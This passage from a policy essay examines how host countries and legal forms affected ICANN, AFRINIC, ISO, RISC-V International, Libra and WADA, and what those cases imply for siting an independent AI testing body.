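In November 2019 the Internet Society, an American non-profit, agreed to sell the company that runs the .org domain to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities, campaign groups and others held about ten million .org names. The company's contract with ICANN required ICANN's approval for the change of control.

The Internet Society would have gained a large endowment for its work on access to the Internet. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10 percent a year for some years and to create a council that could veto certain decisions on free expression. But the deal would have turned a non-profit registry into a commercial one with $360 million of debt. Hundreds of organisations campaigned against it because they feared higher prices and worried that the new owner might suspend a campaign group's domain name to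 please a government.

On April 15, 2020, after ICANN's board had postponed its decision several times, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to urge it to reject the sale. In California the attorney general supervises charitable corporations, which have no shareholders to hold their directors to account. Becerra questioned Ethos's finances, criticized its lack of openness, and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the non-profit community. Fifteen days later the board refused its consent, citing the debt and the loss of the registry's non-profit status.

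Many critics of the sale welcomed Becerra's letter, with good reason. He was asking ICANN to keep the commitment in its articles of incorporation to work for the Internet community as a whole. The Empowered Community had no direct vote on the deal. As a Californian official with legal power over the directors, Becerra could make the board listen, which a charity in Nairobi had no practical way to do. If ICANN had enjoyed full immunity, the board could have ignored his letter.

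The objection to Becerra's intervention is that he answered to California's voters, while people all over the world use .org. He also intervened before the board had decided, with a threat its directors had to take seriously. Ethos complained that ICANN had exceeded its powers. Another attorney general could use the same authority for a cause the campaigners would hate, such as pressing ICANN to act against a registry that served groups unpopular in California. We also cannot know how much the letter changed, because the board had strong reasons of its own to refuse.

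Becerra probably helped ICANN reach the right result, but Brazil had been right to worry about the method he used. California's attorney general would also supervise an AI oversight body set up as a Californian charity. The attorney general's office negotiated conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, so it already has dealings with one of the companies such a body would examine.

### Ukraine's request

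Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains, including .ru, from the root zone and to help shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on March 2, replying that ICANN existed to keep the Internet working, had no authority to punish countries, and would damage trust in the global system by cutting off .ru. The cutoff would also have made it harder for Russians to reach independent news about the war.

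Marby's refusal is good evidence that ICANN does not automatically take its host's side in a war. It is weaker evidence that ICANN could resist its host, because the US government had not ordered it to do anything. In April 2022 the US Treasury issued a licence that allowed American companies to keep providing many Internet services to Russia. If the Treasury had banned all dealings with the manager of .ru, ICANN would have had to seek an exemption or challenge the order in an American court.

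### Why AFRINIC chose Mauritius

Africa's network engineers spent years building their own registry, AFRINIC, so that they would no longer depend on registries on other continents. ICANN recognised it in April 2005. The founders chose Mauritius for its "stable and consistent legal system", as the Number Resource Organization (NRO), the joint body of the world's five regional registries, later reminded the Mauritian government. The country had an independent judiciary, a final court of appeal in London, and no large Internet industry for its government to favour.

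The founders put the registry's technical operations in South Africa, its backup in Egypt and its training in Ghana. BTW Media's *AFRINIC's Mauritius choice* points out that this spread the technical risk but left the company, including its board, assets and members' rights, under one country's courts. The record supports this point, although the outlet seems to favour AFRINIC's main opponent.

That opponent is Cloud Innovation, a company registered in Seychelles and controlled by Lu Heng, a businessman who lives in Hong Kong. AFRINIC gave it 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses in four blocks, starting in July 2013, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. IPv4 is the older type of address, and only about 4.3 billion can exist. Other registries had used up their free stocks, and buyers in recent years have paid roughly $20 to $60 per address. At those prices,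 Cloud Innovation's addresses would be worth between $125 million and $375 million.

AFRINIC's policies were meant to keep scarce IP addresses for networks in Africa, but Cloud Innovation's customers used many of the company's addresses elsewhere. The company thinks address holders should be free to do this. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) calls this policy dispute the root cause of the conflict.

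### Frozen accounts and no board

In 2021 AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaking its service agreement and moved to end the company's membership and take back the addresses. A judge ruled for AFRINIC on July 7. The company appealed, and AFRINIC promised the court that it would not end the membership in the meantime.

On July 23 Cloud Innovation obtained an order freezing AFRINIC's bank accounts, up to $50 million according to Techweez's *Afrinet internet registry placed under receivership* (2023). The judge had heard only Cloud Innovation's side, which courts allow when money might disappear. The court declared the order void on October 15, once AFRINIC could present its case. For those 84 days AFRINIC, a non-profit funded by membership fees, could not freely use its own money.

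The lawsuits multiplied. AFRINIC's *Court Cases*, a list the registry keeps on its website, had reached about 95 matters by June 2026, including one claim for $1.8 billion and another for $80 million for defamation. Cloud Innovation lost or withdrew many of them. These were some of its most important requests:

| Date | What Cloud Innovation asked for | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | A freeze on AFRINIC's bank accounts | Granted it, then voided it after 84 days |
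| September 2021 | Seizure of 6.9 million unused addresses | Dismissed the request after four days |
| March 2023 | A receiver to run AFRINIC | Appointed one that September |
| July 2025 | The winding-up of AFRINIC | Had not decided by November 2026 |
| August 2025 | A halt to the board election | Refused |
| August 2025 | A halt to a government inspection | Granted an interim order |

In 2022 another order, again made after hearing only one side, stopped the annual election of directors. As directors' terms ran out, the board lost its quorum and could no longer make decisions. The chief executive's contract also expired, with no functioning board to appoint a successor. In September 2023 the Supreme Court appointed a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a company, to preserve AFRINIC and organise elections. AFRINIC appealed and lost in October 2024. The court then gave the receiver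 two months to complete the vote, according to the NRO, but he missed the deadline.

The registry's troubles were partly its own fault. For *AfriNIC*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts on the crisis. Some described ambiguous bylaws, directors who never came to meetings, and staff who had improperly allocated addresses for profit before the dispute began. One estimated that only five to ten members usually took part in elections. The interviews are few and anonymous, but they make it hard to blame the host country alone.

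### The elections of 2025

A second receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over in February 2025 and scheduled a vote for June. Before the vote, AFRINIC's members discovered that Cloud Innovation was on the official company register. AFRINIC has two kinds of member. More than 2,000 organisations hold addresses and vote for directors under the bylaws, while Mauritian company law gives further rights to the few people on the register, normally the directors. The entry in effect made Cloud Innovation a participant on the governing board, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC's governance turmoil?* (2025). ICANN and an association of Tanzanian Internet providers challenged the preparations for the vote, but the Supreme Court let it go ahead.

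Members could normally carry only five proxy votes each in the election, but the organisers had accepted any number of powers of attorney, at least one of which turned out to be unauthorised. The chair of the nominations committee suspended the vote, and several parties complained to the police. Two days later the receiver announced that counting had continued, then annulled the election the same evening, according to the *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025) from ISPA, an association of South African Internet providers.

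In July Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks it served. ICANN (2025) called this the latest attempt by a single member to gain control for commercial reasons, and told the receiver that IP addresses were not AFRINIC's assets. If that is right, a liquidator could not sell them to pay creditors. ICANN was also still waiting for the receiver to confirm the state of AFRINIC's backups.

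On July 18 the Mauritian Prime Minister, Navin Ramgoolam, placed AFRINIC under a special provision of company law and ordered an investigation. In his notice, reproduced in Woodcock's *AfriNIC news* (2025), he stated that Africa had received no new IP addresses since November 2024 and that the affair was causing "serious reputational damage to Mauritius as a jurisdiction". A week later the president appointed a Supreme Court judge to investigate, as CircleID's *Mauritius Steps In* reported. Cloud Innovation went to court again, and by August 7 it had an interim order against the investigation.

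The members finally elected a board on September 12, 2025, with an unusually high turnout. The next month, the receiver applied to end his appointment.

### AFRINIC in 2026

AFRINIC's new board has restarted much of the registry's work, but the lawsuits continue. In March 2026 AFRINIC told its members that the litigation had cost millions of dollars and that Cloud Innovation opposed the directors' appointment, the receiver's discharge and any change to the bylaws. In February the board had approved rules for transferring addresses between regions, and another company sued over them within weeks.

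On May 14 the Supreme Court let ICANN join the winding-up case. According to AFRINIC (2026), the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation the same day because its affiliate Larus had published a statement wrongly suggesting that the court had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. In August AFRINIC's board named Mike Silber as chief executive from January 1, 2027, but it still needed the receiver's consent (AFRINIC, 2026).

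Cloud Innovation's name returned to the company register in an entry dated October 9. The company relies on a court order of June 11, 2025, which directed AFRINIC and the registrar to add it as a member. AFRINIC cites an oral ruling, made eight days after that order, that described the company as only a resource member, meaning a holder of addresses. On October 29 the receiver demanded that the registrar remove the name, and sent copies of the demand to the prime minister and the attorney general (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). Cloud Innovation reasonably asks why the receiver did not go back to the court that made the order. The two sides were still arguing in December (Williams, 2026, *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*).

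An unnamed judge told CircleID in Mauritius that the winding-up petition should return to court in February 2027, but no published order confirms the date.

### Whether a small host is a safe one

People who favour small, neutral hosts usually worry about government interference. A country like Mauritius has few reasons to use an international body to serve its own foreign policy, and any sanctions it imposed would have little effect. AFRINIC's history supports this part of the argument. Nothing in it suggests that the Mauritian government wanted to control Africa's internet addresses, and by 2025 the prime minister was trying to rescue the registry.

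But a private company, Cloud Innovation, did the damage, using courts that were open to everyone. The founders had been attracted by the judges' independence, which also meant that a friendly government could not call off the lawsuits or even complete an inspection. The judges were also independent of Cloud Innovation. They voided the account freeze, refused to let the company seize the unused addresses and allowed the election that restored the board. AFRINIC suffered because the courts issued temporary orders quickly but were slow to reach final judgments.

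It is hard to tell how much the size of Mauritius mattered. One expert interviewed by Barhoumi and colleagues thought the crisis might have unfolded differently elsewhere, while another said every regional registry had faced similar litigation. The American and European registries have more money for lawyers, and courts in larger countries may have more experience with such disputes. But those registries are also private-law bodies, so a judge in Virginia or Amsterdam could freeze their accounts too. AFRINIC's legal form, valuable asset and weak internal rules explain most of what happened to it.

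The other registries drew a similar conclusion, and in mid-2022 their coordinating body, the NRO, asked Mauritius to recognise AFRINIC as an international organisation. It hoped this would lead to "more appropriate outcomes" while leaving AFRINIC accountable under local law. But no treaty between states had created AFRINIC, and granting it special status in the middle of a lawsuit would have looked like a favour to one party. Cloud Innovation was also entitled to an independent decision on whether it could keep addresses that its customers' networks depended on. Immunity would have been easier to defend if AFRINIC's contracts had required international arbitration for such disputes from the start.

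Some African governments would rather have more control over AFRINIC than give it more legal immunity. Smart Africa, an alliance of states, has proposed a council of government regulators to oversee the registry, and ICANN signed an agreement to support its work. Supporters hope that governments will stop a private company from capturing the registry. Milton Mueller, an American scholar of Internet governance, replies that nobody would suggest this remedy for the European registry, and that ICANN is contradicting its own principle that states should not be in charge. A council of governments would also do little to protect the registry from a hostile lawsuit unless it came with a treaty.

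A developer that sued a private foundation over a bad test result could have far more money at stake than Cloud Innovation did. The founders could prepare by putting an arbitration clause in every contract, keeping enough money in another country to cover several months of running costs, and letting directors stay in office until an election replaces them. They should also agree in advance on who would take over the work. AFRINIC's existing users kept their addresses throughout the crisis because the database kept running, but new networks had to wait for theirs. A testing body in receivership could likewise leave its old results online, but new models would be released without its tests.

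## ISO, RISC-V International and Libra: technology bodies under Swiss private law

Private bodies choose Switzerland partly for its stability. Founders can also form an association there with almost no formalities, and the government can grant immunity to some bodies not created by treaty. ISO, which publishes technical standards, has been based in Geneva since 1947. RISC-V International, which maintains an open standard for computer chips, moved to Switzerland from the United States in 2020. Libra, a currency project led by Facebook, set up in Geneva in 2019 and left two years later.

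### Associations and foundations

Under the *Swiss Civil Code*, a non-commercial association becomes a legal person as soon as its written articles show that its founders intend to form a corporate body. The articles must also set out the association's aims, resources and organisation. Two founders are enough, although *Creating an association*, a guide from CAGI, Geneva's welcome centre for international staff and charities, recommends three so that a vote can produce a majority. The founders don't need a notary or official approval. An association must enter the commercial register if, for example, it runs a business or must have its accounts audited, but it is a legal person even before it registers.

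An association's members elect its board and can amend its articles. A member who disagrees with a decision has a month to challenge it in court on the grounds that it breaks the law or the articles. No state agency routinely supervises associations.

A foundation is a set of assets dedicated to a purpose. It has a board but no members or owners to check that board, so the state does. Under the Swiss Civil Code's *Art. 84*, the supervisor must make sure the assets serve the declared purpose. Donors, creditors, beneficiaries and former board members, among others, can complain to it. The Federal Supervisory Authority for Foundations (FSAF) covers foundations that work nationally or abroad, and was responsible for 5,515 of them at the end of 2025, according to its *FSAF annual review*. It recently dissolved the Swiss branch of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation for inactivity, organisational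 defects and failure to deposit its starting capital. It had no power over the Delaware foundation of the same name, the only one that was active.

If AI companies joined a testing body set up as an association, they could vote on who ran the organization testing them. A foundation avoids this problem, but nobody can vote out a bad board, and a Swiss official can intervene much as California's attorney general did at ICANN.

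### Who can get immunity

Neither form brings immunity by itself. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lets the government grant immunity to non-profit bodies that are useful internationally and active in international relations, if their presence is of special interest to Switzerland. A body not created by treaty must fit one of the Act's narrower classes. Three matter most here, and the last row of the table covers the organisations the Act excludes.

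| Class | Who qualifies | What it can get | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| International institution | A body built like a treaty organisation, with governmental functions and recognition from states | Full immunity | Global Fund, Gavi |
| Quasi-governmental organisation | A body active in two or more states whose members are mostly states or public bodies | Protected archives, tax exemptions, free movement of money | ISO, IEC |
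| Other international body | A widely recognised body that helps states or international organisations with their usual tasks | Up to full immunity, case by case | Medicines Patent Pool |
| Non-governmental organisation | An association or foundation that works for the public interest in several countries | No immunity, but possible subsidies and tax exemption | Most international charities |

The third column comes largely from the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007). Under the ordinance, a quasi-governmental organisation is not immune from lawsuits, but members of its governing bodies may be immune for their official acts.

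Switzerland had agreements with 46 bodies in July 2025, according to *The 46 organisations and secretariats in Switzerland* (Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations Office, 2025). Thirteen of them are "other international bodies". One of these, the International Code of Conduct Association, is a close precedent for an AI overseer because it is a private-law body that oversees an industry and has had an agreement on privileges and immunities since November 2019. It brings together private security companies, governments and campaign groups, certifies and monitors the companies, and handles complaints about them.

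But it started work in 2013, so it waited six years for that agreement. Interpeace, a peacebuilding group, waited 24 years. The Afghan Fund, which holds reserves of Afghanistan's central bank, was the quickest, but it still took about 17 months, even with the backing of the American and Swiss governments. A new AI body could hardly show wide recognition in its first year, so it would probably have no immunity when it published its first unwelcome results.

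The government can also withdraw immunity in cases of abuse. Before it signs a headquarters agreement, it must make sure that the body has a satisfactory way to settle contract disputes and claims involving its staff. The founders of a testing body would therefore need an arbitration scheme ready when they applied.

### ISO and the AI management standard

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is an association of 174 national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies, like China's, while the American member is a private non-profit. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, sets standards for electrical technology and has 62 full members. The two run a joint committee on information technology, whose AI subcommittee has written dozens of standards.

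Experts from companies, universities and governments draft an ISO standard, and the national bodies vote on it. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. China and the United States have one vote each. Large companies have more influence than the voting rules alone would give them, because they can afford to send engineers to years of meetings.

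Switzerland gives ISO fairly modest help. A 2006 agreement exempted ISO from value-added tax and its foreign employees from tax on their ISO salaries, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council concludes a tax agreement with ISO* (2006). A company could still sue ISO in Geneva, but would have little reason to, because ISO never decides whether a particular product or company meets its standards.

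In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. To follow it, an organisation has to write an AI policy, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, including ones for data quality and incident reporting. The standard does not limit what a model may do or set a score it must reach in a safety test.

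Nobody has to follow it unless somebody with power over them requires it, which can happen in three ways.

- A customer writes it into a contract. A bank buying an AI service, for example, can insist that the supplier hold a certificate.
- A certifier checks it. ISO does not issue certificates, so companies hire private auditors, and national accreditation bodies check the auditors. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.
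- A legislature or regulator refers to it. Colorado's AI law, as legislators passed it in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that could help a company defend itself against an enforcement action.

A trade treaty adds some pressure on governments by requiring World Trade Organization members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU was not satisfied with ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI Act. European standards bodies drafted their own quality management standard, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to an organisation's aims, while the Act addresses risks to the public's health, safety and rights.

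ISO is therefore an oversight body only in that it sets requirements. Governments accept its work because their own national bodies helped write it and because they can ignore it. A certificate can also mislead the public, since a company with excellent documentation can still release a dangerous model.

### Why RISC-V International left Delaware

Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic commands that software can give it. Intel and AMD control one of the two leading instruction sets, and the British company Arm licenses the other for a fee. RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is a free alternative that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2010. Anyone can read the specification and design a chip that follows it. A foundation in Delaware with 36 founding members took over the standard in 2015.

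In December 2018 the RISC-V Foundation told members that it intended to move. A year later its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said it had faced no restrictions but that members were "concerned about possible geopolitical disruption", Reuters reported. Companies planning to spend years designing chips around RISC-V wanted to be sure they would keep access to it. The group incorporated as a Swiss association in March 2020.

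The members had recent reasons to worry. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The IEEE, an engineering society incorporated in New York, then barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals, but lifted the ban within days. Although it was headquartered in Cambridge, England, Arm also told its employees to suspend business with Huawei, because Arm's designs contained American technology. It resumed some licensing after deciding that its newer designs were sufficiently British in origin.

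RISC-V International states that its move was not a response to any one country or event and did not circumvent any existing restriction. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, argues instead that the group left to avoid possible breaches of American sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. The dates partly support RISC-V International, which announced its intention to move five months before the Huawei listing. But American export policy towards China was already tightening in 2018, so members could have guessed which companies might be listed.

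### What American export law covers

The Swiss seat changed less than either account implies. American export rules do not apply to most technology that anyone can freely obtain, so the published RISC-V specification would have been outside them even if the organisation had stayed in Delaware. The rules can apply to unpublished know-how, so an American engineer who explains a confidential chip design to a Huawei employee may need a licence, even if they meet in Zurich. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed licences to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rules can cover a chip made in Taiwan with American tools, whichever instruction set it uses.

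After the Huawei listing, American companies were unsure what they could say at standards meetings that Huawei attended. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department let them share some less sensitive technology with Huawei for writing standards, and it later extended the exception to other listed companies. Standards bodies can use the exception in Switzerland or New York because it depends on the kind of work they do.

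The move took RISC-V International itself out of direct American control, although its American directors and staff are still subject to it. A Delaware corporation has to obey every American sanction, and a federal judge can give it orders directly. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, also gives the Swiss association operational support, which may include accounting, legal work and computer infrastructure. In October 2024 Linux maintainers removed about a dozen Russian developers from the operating system's list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. RISC-V International could face similar demands through its suppliers, as the International Criminal Court has. It was not among the 46 bodies on the Swiss list, and immunity in Switzerland would not protect it from such demands.

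### Pressure from Washington

In November 2023 lawmakers from both parties asked the Commerce Department to act, arguing that a 2018 export-control law already allowed it to require licences for Americans who work with China on RISC-V (House China Select Committee, 2023). They described the move to Switzerland as a possible attempt to avoid American restrictions in advance, and cited a report that China had accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. Marco Rubio, then a senator, accused China of using open designs "to dodge our sanctions", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

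Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, said that governments regulate open technical discussion less often than physical products but could do so, Dawn reported. Such a rule would probably face a free-speech challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won rulings that American export controls on encryption code were unconstitutional, and the government later relaxed the controls.

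The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the security implications. On September 30, 2025, Senator Mark Warner raised the subject again in a letter to the department's head of export controls, expressing concern that American companies in open-source projects and standards bodies were inadvertently giving China a lasting strategic advantage (Warner, 2025). His office's press release, *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025), singled out close work with Chinese national champions, including some on the Entity List.

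The lawmakers' concern is reasonable, because a free instruction set helps Chinese companies that might lose access to Arm's. But excluding Americans would do little to prevent that. CSIS counted 24 members in the top tier, including 12 Chinese and nine American. If the nine left, Chinese organisations would make up 12 of the remaining 15 and would have much more say over a standard that American companies such as Nvidia also use.

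RISC-V International has grown from 236 members in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025. *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research* (Shen, 2026) reports that Qi Xiaoning, a vice-president at the Chinese company Alibaba, said in July 2026 that companies around the world were still building a single RISC-V ecosystem. Qi had an interest in saying this, because Alibaba designs RISC-V chips and would suffer from a split, but the American companies have not left either.

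Publishing its specifications protects RISC-V more than being based in Switzerland does. A laboratory testing unreleased models could not rely on the same protection, because governments would value it for handling material that companies keep secret. The Biden administration's short-lived chip export rules would also have covered the weights of the most advanced models, unless developers had published them.

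### Libra in Geneva and Washington

Facebook announced Libra on June 18, 2019, with 27 partners that included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. People would use their phones to send each other digital coins, backed by a reserve of bank deposits and government bonds in several currencies. An association in Geneva would manage the reserve and the network. Facebook would have one vote in the association, like every other member, but it could offer the coins to its more than two billion users.

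Finance ministries and central banks feared that a private currency on this scale could weaken monetary policy, cause a run on the reserve or help criminals move money. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said in September that Europe could not authorise Libra under those conditions. Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in July that the project could not go ahead until its backers had dealt with serious concerns about privacy, money laundering and financial stability.

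The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, was more welcoming. It said in September that Libra would need a payment system licence, and extra safeguards wherever it took on risks like a bank's. But FINMA insisted on an internationally coordinated approach, and by April 2020 it was in contact with more than 20 foreign supervisors and central banks. Switzerland, a small country with a large banking industry, had good reason not to approve a world currency over their objections.

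American politicians could put pressure on Libra's members without acting against the association itself. On October 8, 2019, two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, warned the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe to expect close scrutiny of all their payment business if they stayed. Three days later the three companies withdrew. PayPal had already left. The senators had no power to order the companies to leave, but the companies depended on regulators' goodwill in businesses worth far more to them than Libra.

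On October 23 Mark Zuckerberg promised Congress that Facebook would not take part in launching Libra anywhere in the world until all the relevant American regulators approved. Swiss law did not require this promise, but it meant that a licence from FINMA would not be enough for Facebook to take part.

The association tried to make the project more acceptable. In April 2020 it proposed coins tied to single currencies, such as the dollar, and applied for the Swiss licence. In December it changed its name to Diem. In May 2021 it withdrew the application and announced it would move its main operations to the United States, where Silvergate, a California bank, would issue a dollar coin. American regulators still would not approve the project. In January 2022 Diem sold its assets to Silvergate for about $182 million and began winding up. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal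 regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, later wrote that Federal Reserve officials told the participating banks that the Fed could not forbid a launch but was not comfortable with it. Marcus is not a neutral witness, but his account fits what happened to Visa and Mastercard. A regulator can stop a project without a legal prohibition if it supervises the companies whose help the project needs.

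Diem failed in both Switzerland and the United States, so its original Swiss seat is hard to blame. Regulators did not stop every private digital dollar. Tether, whose issuer was registered in the British Virgin Islands, had about $78 billion of tokens in circulation when Diem closed. Libra alarmed governments because of Facebook's reach and poor privacy record, which would have been the same wherever the project was based.

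### Dean Ball's proposal for private governance

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, thinks private bodies could oversee frontier AI better than a single government regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that a government authorise and supervise several such bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misused its models.

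The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards to stop them from attracting customers by being lenient. They would oversee the whole company rather than a particular model, because developers now update models almost weekly. Ball discloses that he was a fellow at Fathom, which has campaigned for a similar system in California.

Ball also holds that private bodies can cross borders more easily than governments. ISO is the best evidence for this, since a company in Brazil and another in South Korea can use the same standard without their governments signing anything. RISC-V International also supports the claim. It changed countries about 15 months after announcing its intention, faster than any treaty organisation could have, and American and Chinese companies kept working together in it through years of hostility between their governments.

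Libra was a private body, like ISO and RISC-V International, but governments stopped it before it made any payments. It planned to run a payment system, which needs government permission almost everywhere, while ISO and RISC-V International publish voluntary standards. A private body can easily work across borders as long as it needs nothing from the governments of the countries where it operates.

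Ball's certifiers would need every government to cooperate, because the main reward they offer developers is protection from lawsuits, which requires a change in the law. A certificate that protected a developer in Texas would not bind a judge in Munich unless Germany authorised the same certifier or agreed to recognise its certificates. Such recognition has a precedent in certification to ISO standards, where accreditation bodies in many countries accept one another's work, so a certificate issued in Japan can satisfy a customer in Canada. But a customer who accepts a foreign certificate takes a commercial risk of their own, whereas a government that granted protection from lawsuits because of one would be limiting its citizens' right to compensation.

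A certifier would also need to see unpublished test results, and perhaps weights, which exemptions for published technology do not cover. If the certifier were based in Geneva and employed Chinese engineers, an American developer might need an export licence before showing those engineers any of this material.

Ball's plan also makes the authorising government the certifier's supervisor. If the US government were the only supervisor, the Chinese government would have no more reason to trust the certifier's findings than those of an American agency. A certifier authorised by ten countries would look more neutral, but it would have ten supervisors, and each could end the certifier's business in its country by withdrawing authorisation.

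## The World Anti-Doping Agency and the sports court in Lausanne

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private body that checks the work of about 700 sports organisations, including anti-doping agencies that governments run or pay for. It already has much of the government cooperation that Ball's certifiers would need. Governments pay half its costs, almost all of them have joined a treaty that supports its rules, and some have changed their laws after a bad audit. WADA has no police and relies on other sports bodies to ban an offending country's flag from events.

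### A Swiss foundation in Montreal

In 1998 French police found banned drugs in team cars and hotel rooms at the Tour de France. The scandal convinced governments that sports federations could not police themselves. The Council of Europe's *Constitutive instrument of Foundation of the World Anti-Doping Agency* (1999) records that the International Olympic Committee (IOC), a Swiss association, signed the deed creating WADA before a Lausanne notary on November 10, 1999.

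WADA started work in Lausanne, where the IOC is based, and then held a contest for a permanent headquarters. Bonn, Stockholm and Vienna dropped out in successive rounds, and Montreal beat Lausanne by 17 votes to 15, according to Sportcal's *WADA Makes Montreal its Permanent Headquarters*. The board chose Montreal on August 21, 2001, and Paquin (2026) marked the anniversary in *25 ans de l'AMA à Montréal*.

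The staff moved, but WADA remained a Swiss foundation, and a Swiss official supervises how it uses its assets. Its hosting agreement with Montreal runs until the end of 2031, according to Montréal International's *WADA extends and expands its presence in Montréal* (2019). In November 2026 the board approved a competition in 2027 to choose the headquarters, which Montreal could lose. WADA will be able to bargain with cities while it still has more than four years left in its current offices, an advantage the investment-law centre did not have.

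WADA is legally based in Switzerland but operates from Canada, so it must obey both countries' laws. Its database in Canada holds athletes' medical details and daily whereabouts. European data protection authorities doubted that Quebec's privacy law was strong enough, so in 2015 Canada's parliament extended the federal privacy law to WADA. Neither host could keep the data safe from a third government, and in 2016 Russian military intelligence stole athletes' medical records from the database and published them. American prosecutors later alleged that Russian officers had also travelled to Lausanne to break into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting an anti-doping conference.

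### Half governments, half sport

Governments and the Olympic movement have equal numbers of seats on WADA's board, and the Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so neither can control the agency alone. But the Olympic movement includes the federations that WADA checks, and a federation that wants clean sport may also want its biggest stars at the next championship. If AI companies paid half the costs of a testing body on the same terms, they would have half the votes on how strictly it tested them and would need only one friendly government for a majority.

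The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets out its rules in the *World Anti-Doping Code* (2020). The current edition took effect in January 2021, and a revised one replaces it on January 1, 2027. Sports organisations accept the Code by signing it. Many governments cannot legally bind themselves to a private document, so they negotiated a treaty through UNESCO, the International Convention against Doping in Sport. UNESCO's members adopted it in October 2005, and more than 190 states have joined.

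The convention commits states to the principles of the Code, but the Code is not part of the treaty. The list of banned substances is in a binding annex. WADA revises the list every year, and UNESCO notifies governments, which have 45 days to object. The new list becomes part of the treaty unless two-thirds of them object, though a single state can opt out of a change. Governments could do the same for AI by putting a list of required safety tests in an annex, which a technical body could update without renegotiating the treaty.

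The private rules also push states to join the convention. Under the Code, the IOC accepts bids for the Olympic Games only from countries whose governments have joined. A government that wants to host the Games therefore has to support a system it cannot run by itself.

### From an audit to the loss of a flag

WADA has followed a formal procedure against organisations that break the Code since April 2018.

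1. WADA sends a questionnaire or a team of auditors to an organisation that has signed the Code, such as a national anti-doping agency. They check, for example, whether it tests enough athletes and whether national law lets it follow the Code.
2. WADA lists what the agency must correct, with deadlines.
3. If the agency misses them, a review committee of outside experts examines the case. On its advice, WADA's Executive Committee can formally allege non-compliance and propose penalties.
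4. The agency has 21 days to dispute the allegation. If it stays silent, the finding and the penalties become final.
5. If it objects, the case goes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, where WADA has to prove its allegation. The arbitrators can change the penalties.
6. The IOC, the federations and everyone else who signed the Code must apply the result. They can refuse to fly the country's flag, exclude its officials and athletes, and take their championships elsewhere.

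In October 2021 WADA declared the Indonesian and Thai anti-doping agencies non-compliant after neither disputed WADA's allegations. When Indonesia won the men's world team badminton championship that month, its players had to celebrate without the national flag. Thailand's government changed its anti-doping law by emergency decree in December. WADA reinstated both countries in February 2022.

Thailand gave way within three months, much faster than any state has yielded to the International Atomic Energy Agency over a serious breach. But Thailand could comply easily and had no secret programme to protect. An equivalent penalty for an AI developer might come from cloud companies, insurers and large customers that agreed to deal only with developers in good standing. They would have to agree in advance to accept the testing body's findings, as the federations do, and keep accepting them even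 when a popular product failed.

### Russia's two-year penalty

A German television documentary in December 2014 exposed systematic doping in Russian athletics. WADA declared the Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant in November 2015. In 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, described from the United States how he and Russian security officers had swapped athletes' dirty urine samples for clean ones at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Investigators working for WADA concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had benefited from the scheme.

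WADA recommended barring Russia from the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, but the IOC left the decision to each sport's federation, and more than 270 Russians competed. WADA could not impose a penalty itself, so it wrote the 2018 procedure.

In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data by the end of the year. WADA's experts obtained the data in January 2019 and found that someone had deleted some results and planted false messages to incriminate Rodchenkov. On December 9, 2019, its Executive Committee proposed four years of penalties. RUSADA disputed them, and a CAS panel gave its decision on December 17, 2020.

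| | WADA's proposal | CAS's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | Two years, until December 16, 2022 |
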